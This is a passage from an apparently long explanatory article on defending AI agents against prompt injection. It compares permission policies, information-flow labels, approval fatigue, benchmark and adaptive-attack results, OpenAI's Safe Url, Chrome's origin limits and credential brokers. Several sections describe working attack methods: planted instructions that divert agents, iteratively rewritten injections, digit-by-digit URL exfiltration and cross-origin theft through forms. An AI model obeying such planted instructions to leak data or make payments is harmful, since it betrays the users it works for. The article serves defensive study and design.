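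Zheng and colleagues' prototype restricts the model further by accepting a report's destination only from the user's request. Each of the other parts of a permission also has one kind of source. Workflow instructions supply the procedure, and the tool's definition supplies the form of the call. The model can draft a permission narrower than the user's request but not a broader one. This removes the approval problem in step 4, since no email can add a destination. But Dana has to name the destination herself, so the agent could not take Bob's address from the meeting notes.

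| Type of policy | What its writer knows | Where judgment remains |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | The tools and the organization, but not the task | An expert must anticipate how people will use each tool |
| Conseca | The request and context the developer trusts | A model decides what the task requires |
| Progent | The request and, later, tool results that may be hostile | Someone must approve each expansion |
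| Tied to task and source | The request, with a fixed role for every other source | The user must state the important details |

Progent can also combine model-written policies with fixed ones. An organization, a developer and a user, in order of priority, can each add rules that no model-written policy can override. Dana's employer could use such a rule to forbid payments to unlisted accounts, even if the model writes a policy allowing them after reading an invoice.

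### Approvals and tired users

When a policy blocks a useful action, many systems ask the user to approve it. This approval prompt is similar to a fallback login. In the downgrade study, an attacker who couldn't use the victim's security key got a one-time code instead. Likewise, an attacker whose tool call is blocked can still succeed if the user approves it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. A more informative test used dangerous commands. Human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a website that reported on the test. They blocked about 17% early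 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic's default mode on most of its plans now uses such a classifier. The classifier seems clearly better than tired users, but it is a detection defense, so an attacker could look for commands among the 11% it missed.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. Users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, such as disliking the approach. Still, a plan gives users more context than a single command, and they see far fewer plans than commands.

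### Measuring how often an agent has to ask

Kolluri and colleagues argue that information-flow control should get credit for reducing the number of these approval prompts, and they propose two measures of how much it helps. Many agents ask for approval before every action with serious consequences, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action fails its policy.

Let *v* be the number of tool calls in a run that fail the policy and so need a person's approval. Human-in-the-loop load, or HITL load, is the sum of *v* over all the tasks the agent completes successfully. The task completion rate at *k*, written TCR@*k*, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than *k* approvals each:

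TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v* ≤ *k*) / (number of tasks).

TCR@0 counts only tasks the agent completes without asking anyone. With no limit on *k*, the measure becomes the ordinary completion rate.

Suppose Dana's to-do list arrives in an untrusted email and has ten items, each requiring one tool call that needs a trusted decision. If the agent reads the email, everything it decides afterwards is untrusted, so Dana must approve all ten calls. This adds 10 to the HITL load, and the task counts toward TCR@*k* only when *k* is at least 10. The agent could instead ask Dana to endorse the email. If she agrees, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent makes all ten calls without asking again. This adds 1 to the load, and the task counts when *k* is at least 1.

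The researchers built Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES that tries to keep the number of requests low. It can see the labels and policies, so it can avoid plans that the software would block. Before it opens a variable containing untrusted data, it has to explain why and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It then chooses whether to ask for endorsement. If it only needs the data to answer a question, it can open the variable without asking, because no later call will need approval.

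The table gives results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Agent | HITL load | Tasks completed without approval (TCR@0) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Adds labels and policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted data | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With a newer model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). HITL load leaves out failed tasks, so failing at tasks that need many approvals can lower an agent's load. TCR@*k* doesn't have this flaw, and Prudentia did better than FIDES on TCR@0 with both models.

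The researchers also used WASP, a benchmark in which browser agents post comments or upvote posts on copies of GitLab and Reddit. Prudentia needed no approvals in the 84 test cases, and no attack succeeded. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model and site. If nobody stopped it, attacks diverted it from its task in 15% to 61% of cases. WASP is an easy test for Prudentia because an agent can post a comment or upvote without reading any untrusted text.

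No people took part in these experiments. The researchers counted the approvals an agent would need and assumed that users would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. The numbers are good evidence that labels reduce interruptions, but they don't measure how safely people answer the remaining prompts. The Claude Code test suggests that users would miss many attacks.

### What a mistaken endorsement permits

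Suppose an attacker adds an eleventh item to Dana's list, asking the agent to email the company's salary file to an outside address. With separate approvals, Dana would see a prompt for that email. She might approve it out of habit after ten harmless ones, but she would have a chance to notice the address. If she endorses the whole list at once, she won't see a separate prompt for the email.

The endorsement also removes the protection against leaks. The email fails the permitted-flow policy because the outside recipient isn't allowed to read the file. But once Dana has endorsed the list, the decision to send the file counts as trusted, so the email passes the trusted-action policy and the software allows it. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately gave users no general way to make secret data public, because whether that is appropriate depends on the situation. But endorsing text that asks for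 secret data can have much the same effect.

One prompt may still be safer than ten if Dana reads it properly, which depends partly on what it shows her. The policy check triggers the prompt, so an attacker can't prevent it from appearing but may be able to influence its contents. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from and how the software has labeled it, but leave the design to future work. Microsoft says its own approval prompts are still coarse. A developer could limit what an endorsement allows, for example to calendar entries and payments to known accounts, so that one mistake couldn't release the salary file.

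### What an expert can settle in advance

Many of these decisions don't depend on Dana's task. An expert can decide how to label public web pages and external mail, and can set the system to treat unlabeled data as both untrusted and private and to keep the user's words separate from summaries. Someone who knows a tool well can write its policy. An employer can set limits that no model or employee may override, such as a list of approved payees. Specialists make these decisions once for all users and have time to test them, as with a company's list of related origins for its passkeys.

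An expert can't know in advance whether Dana's manager really wrote today's to-do list, or whether Bob should receive a document he has never seen. Someone has to answer these questions during the task. A model can answer them, as in Claude Code's auto mode, but then security depends on detection again. Dana can answer them instead, but the information she needs often isn't on her screen, and she may have to call her manager.

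## Test results and use in products

Google reported that nobody had phished its employees' work accounts since it began requiring security keys. No company has published a similar record for agents with structural defenses. The evidence so far consists of benchmark results, many of them published by the defenses' designers, and companies' accounts of how they protect their products.

A clean record would be hard to interpret because attacks on agents outside the laboratory are still fairly new. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar of the security company Sophos notes that the best-known attacks are research demonstrations and that no large company has yet suffered a widely publicized disaster. That may change. A Google study cited by McKerchar found that malicious instructions planted in public web pages increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

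### Results on AgentDojo

Most published figures come from the benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024). It gives an agent simulated tools for office work, Slack, banking and travel, and 97 tasks such as paying a bill described in a file. For each test, the benchmark plants an instruction in data the agent will read and checks whether the agent carried it out. Pairing the tasks with different attackers' goals produces 629 test cases. The main scores are the share of tasks the agent completes and the share of attacks that succeed. *AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple. The most widely used attack presents the planted instruction as an important message that the agent must deal with first.

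Costa and colleagues reported in 2025 that no attack on FIDES succeeded on this benchmark under suitable policies. Without policy checks, some attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES, so hiding untrusted data was not enough by itself.

FIDES also outperformed a basic planner that reads everything directly when the same policies applied to both. It completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. With o1, it performed nearly as well as a person choosing the tool calls. The basic planner does worse because reading untrusted text restricts its later calls. Without any policies, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner, which is a fair measure of how much its extra machinery reduces performance.

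CaMeL's 2025 results show a similar drawback. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and stopped every attack of the kinds it was meant to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, so running the agent would cost nearly three times as much. The Progent paper reports that attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

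These models are now old. A current model would probably lose fewer tasks under CaMeL, because it can write better programs in advance. But current models resist AgentDojo's attacks without help, so we would learn less about the defense by repeating the test today.

### How fixed attacks flatter a defense

A defense can get credit for the model's own resistance. The standard AgentDojo attack almost never worked against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so even a defense that did nothing would have scored almost perfectly.

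A fixed attack may also be the wrong kind for testing a structural defense. AgentDojo's planted instructions mostly ask for an extra tool call, which a structural defense is built to refuse. An attacker who knew the design would try to get the same result by altering a call the agent was already going to make, for example by supplying a false address for the recipient. Attacks of this kind succeeded against CaMeL a quarter of the time when researchers switched off its policies.

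Benchmarks can also underrate a defense. In one AgentDojo test, the planted instruction is in the main text of a website whose owner is assumed to be honest. Li and colleagues object that a real attacker would more likely have to buy an advertisement on the page. A defense that trusted the owner's text but not advertisements would be sensible, yet it would fail the test.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) argue in *Conflux* that a benchmark measures how a model responds to particular attacks and cannot show that a defense would contain the model whatever it did. To show containment, they use a proof and a program that explores every state of a simplified version of the defense, up to a limit. Neither method shows that the real software matches the simplified version, and someone still has to audit the organization's permissions. Their AgentDojo runs covered only tasks that read data, so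 they don't count them as evidence about harmful actions.

### Attacks that adapt to the defense

AutoDojo replaces AgentDojo's fixed attacks with ones that change. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a planted instruction, told it how many of a group of tasks the instruction had hijacked, and asked it to work out why the instruction had failed on the rest. Gemini then wrote a new version, and the process ran for six rounds. The researchers did not tell Gemini which defense the agent was using. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

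| Defense | How it works | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Removes instructions from incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions, with a model to approve changes | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's perfect score against the fixed attack was a poor measure of its security, since six rounds of rewriting got the attack past it more than a quarter of the time. Adapted attacks succeeded against Progent only 7.7% of the time, not clearly more often than the fixed attack. When a user's request is vague, Progent often permits only tools that read data, so it blocks an attacker's payment or message however the instruction is worded.

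CaMeL was the most secure defense overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. Its security is unsurprising, because AutoDojo mainly improves an attack's wording and CaMeL's checks don't depend on wording. The result is good evidence that CaMeL's software works as intended, but weaker evidence about whether an attacker could exploit a badly chosen policy.

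Progent lowered the share of completed tasks by at most seven percentage points in these tests, but by far more on AgentDyn, the benchmark on which CaMeL could not complete any tasks. With Progent, GPT-4o completed 7% of AgentDyn's tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 25%. Without a defense, each model completed more than half. AgentDyn's tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent has more tools to choose from. Li and colleagues found that Progent's policy-writing model made mistakes about which tools to allow, and these accumulated until the agent could use almost none of them.

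In the same tests, Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to ignore planted instructions, had the best balance. It completed 55% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded 9% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues note that adaptive attacks beat Meta SecAlign 96% of the time in an earlier study with different settings. So although the result seems to favor training over structure, 9% is clearly not a safe estimate of a determined attacker's success rate.

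Some newer structural defenses reduce task completion much less. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks, just before each tool call runs, whether untrusted data could have influenced the call and whether the user's request authorizes its effects. Across eight benchmarks, PACE had or tied for the lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons, and its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent.

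In a small adaptive test of PACE, attacks failed on all 30 targets. This is encouraging, but if the targets were independent, zero successes in 30 would rule out only success rates above about 10%, at 95% confidence. The experiments also used a different version of PACE from the one the proofs cover. This version can let a call through after proposing to block it, which makes the agent more useful but can remove part of the guarantee.

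### An independent test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack aimed at its weakest part, the model that writes and updates the policy. The planted text described the harmful action as a routine step that was already authorized, to get the policy model to permit it. The agent and the policy model both used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three runs of the test.

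| Application | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |

Progent reduced attack success to about a sixth, and the adapted attack succeeded less often than the standard one. The researchers think that disguising the instruction as routine may have made the agent less likely to follow it. If so, the low figure is partly due to a weak attack.

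The office tasks are not a useful test of Progent, because even without a defense the small model read the planted instructions and went on answering the user's question. The other two applications had only eight user tasks each, and the researchers used a single attack template. Their results agree with those of Progent's designers, who had tried several adaptive attacks with GPT-4o and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Both groups put far less effort into attacking Progent than Nasr and colleagues put into breaking earlier defenses.

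The defense also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. A larger model would probably write better policies and complete more tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues propose a harder test, in which the attacker knows the policy. The attacks would include forging the source of data, tricking users into approving actions, and leaking secrets through side channels. They also single out attacks that use only actions the agent already has permission to take. These seem the most important to test, because even a policy that works perfectly can allow them.

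### OpenAI's Safe Url

Products have mostly adopted narrower checks than CaMeL's. One such check protects against leaks through web addresses. When an agent opens an address, the server receives the whole address and usually logs it. A planted instruction could get Dana's agent to open an address on the attacker's site that ends with her phone number. The agent might do this in the background to load an image, and Dana would see nothing unusual.

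OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the company's defense, called Safe Url:

1. A crawler collects addresses from the public web, much as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to open an address, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is in the index, the agent opens it.
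4. If it isn't, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites instead. But a trusted site can redirect the agent to an untrusted one, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

This check is one of the closest in current products to WebAuthn's comparison of domain names. It works even if the attacker has completely deceived the model, because it tests whether an address is in the index and doesn't rely on the model's judgment. An attacker can add addresses to the index by publishing them, but must do so before learning Dana's phone number.

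That still leaves a way to leak short secrets. The attacker could publish ten pages, one for each digit, and get the agent to spell out a six-digit code in six visits. Every address would pass the check. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* discusses tricks of this kind and suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address more than once in a session, which would make such leaks harder but not impossible. The article also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of a feature.

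According to OpenAI, Safe Url covers page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in its Deep Research agent. The company says most attacks on ChatGPT try to send information from a conversation to an outsider, and most of those it knows of fail because the model refuses. Safe Url is for the remaining cases. OpenAI doesn't report how many of these cases there are or how often users approve a transfer they should have stopped.

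### Origin limits in Chrome

Google launched an agent called auto browse in Chrome in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). The agent can open websites and click for the user, who may already be logged in to a bank and an email account in the same browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google planned to limit the sites such an agent could use.

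In this design, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each task. The agent may only read pages from origins on the first list, but it may also click and type on pages from origins on the second. Suppose Dana asks the agent to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe site would go on the read-only list and the grocer's site on the read-write list. A comment under the recipe might tell the agent to open the site of Dana's bank, but that site is on neither list. Chrome can also hide parts of a page that come from unlisted origins, such as advertisements.

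The agent can ask to visit a new origin during the task. A separate model then decides whether the site is relevant to what Dana asked for. A closely related model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it. Both models see a description of the proposed step but no raw web content, so an attacker cannot use a web page to give them instructions directly.

Google says the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this arrangement, but Chrome's planning model reads untrusted content and CaMeL's doesn't. An attacker can therefore deceive Chrome's planner into proposing a harmful step, and security then depends on whether the second model recognizes the problem. The second model would probably reject a visit to Dana's bank during a grocery order, but a fake grocer's site would be harder to reject because it looks relevant to the task.

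Some of Chrome's other protections don't need a model's judgment. When the model writes a web address, Chrome lets the agent open it only if it is a known public address, which is similar to Safe Url. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks.

The first version of the origin limits simplified the full design by tracking only the read-write list. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), the most recent account, still describes the critic, limits on which origins the agent can use, and human approval for important actions, but doesn't say whether Chrome now keeps the read-only list as well. Google runs automated attacks to test these protections and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach, but neither account gives an attack success rate.

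### Stealing data from another site

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) showed what can go wrong when an agent can see several origins at once. They tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. In their main attack, the user visits a malicious page that displays another site, such as a bank, inside a frame. The browser's same-origin policy normally prevents the malicious page from reading the frame.

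The user then asks the agent for a summary. The attacker has planted an instruction to include the frame's contents in the summary and type it into a form on the page. The form automatically sends the summary to the attacker. Safe Url's guarantee covers only data in addresses that the agent opens, so it does not cover text typed into a form.

The researchers demonstrated this theft on ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the conditions for it, provided that a prompt injection succeeded. The other site must allow pages to display it in a frame and must have fairly loose cookie settings, which many sensitive sites avoid. An advertisement could also steal data from the page around it.

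OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete attack starting from a prompt injection. That is a reasonable standard for a bug bounty, but it leaves out the main finding. In several products, keeping sites apart now depended on the model's resistance to deception, whereas browsers used to do this regardless of what anyone believed. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access to pages, which made them more secure but limited what the agents could do. The tests took place around the launch of auto browse, and any of these browsers may have changed since.

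### Labels in Microsoft's tools

Microsoft has gone furthest in releasing a general labeling system. The version of FIDES in its Agent Framework is experimental and so far supports only Python agents. It hides untrusted content from the main model by default, so developers can already use the split design without building it themselves.

In an example from Microsoft, an agent sorts bug reports for a public project, and the main model reads the reports directly. An attacker adds a footer to a report, asking the agent to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The model may follow this instruction and open the file. But the software labels the contents private, and the tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

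GitHub's Copilot command-line tool also has experimental support for labels, which users must switch on. Microsoft says the feature enforces policies for selected tools from GitHub's own server and doesn't yet support other servers. An agent that combines GitHub with email or a company database therefore wouldn't be fully protected. Microsoft's announcements describe how these features work but contain no results from companies using them.

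Few products have fully adopted structural defenses. McKerchar found in a 2026 review that no mainstream coding agent, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. McKerchar advises companies to assume that an attacker will deceive the model, and to limit the damage with tools they can deploy now. Sandboxes are the most common of these tools, but they are off by default in many agents. They also do nothing to prevent misuse of the accounts an agent needs for its work.

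### Passkeys and credential brokers for agents

A passkey protects an agent from a fake site the same way it protects a person, even if the agent mistakes the site for the bank's. The agent also can't reveal the private key in a message, because it never has the key.

Password managers can provide part of this protection. Chrome's agent can sign in to a site with a stored password only if the user confirms, and Parker says the model has no direct access to the password. Passwords that the user types may be less safe. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some browser agents could read text in password fields even though the screen showed only dots.

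Agents often connect to services with API keys, secret strings that identify a program. Developers can keep these keys from the model with a credential broker, a separate program that stores them and uses them on the agent's behalf. In the simplest version, the agent writes a request and the broker adds the key. McKerchar points out that a deceived agent could address the request to the attacker's server, and a broker that didn't check the address would send the key there, just as a password works wherever Dana types it.

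A stricter broker lets the agent choose only from a fixed set of operations, such as listing a firewall's rules. The broker writes the request itself and sends each key only to the service it belongs to, which gives an ordinary API key much of the protection of an origin-bound credential. Someone has to define every operation in advance, so the agent can't explore a new service by itself. McKerchar found no single project that provided all of this.

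Keeping the secret away from the agent prevents theft of the secret but not misuse of the account.

| What the attacker tries | Agent that knows Dana's password | Agent that uses a passkey or a strict broker |
|---|---|---|
| A fake bank asks the agent to log in | The attacker can get the password | The attacker gets nothing usable |
| A planted instruction asks the agent to post its credentials | The attacker can get the password | The agent has no credentials to post |
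| A planted instruction asks the agent to pay the attacker from Dana's real account | The payment can go through | **The payment can still go through** |

In the last row, the agent is on the real site with a valid login, as Dana was when she paid the fake invoice. A broker can reduce the damage by offering no payment operation, or by allowing payments only to approved accounts.

A passkey can also protect an individual action. McKerchar describes a broker that stores a credential in encrypted form and can decrypt it only after the user approves a particular request with a fingerprint or similar gesture. The method relies on an optional WebAuthn feature that derives an encryption key from the passkey. A deceived agent might click an "OK" button on the screen, but it can't fake this approval. However, the user has to be available, and each approval takes from a few seconds to a few minutes.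 McKerchar therefore recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking a person only about rare ones that are hard to undo.
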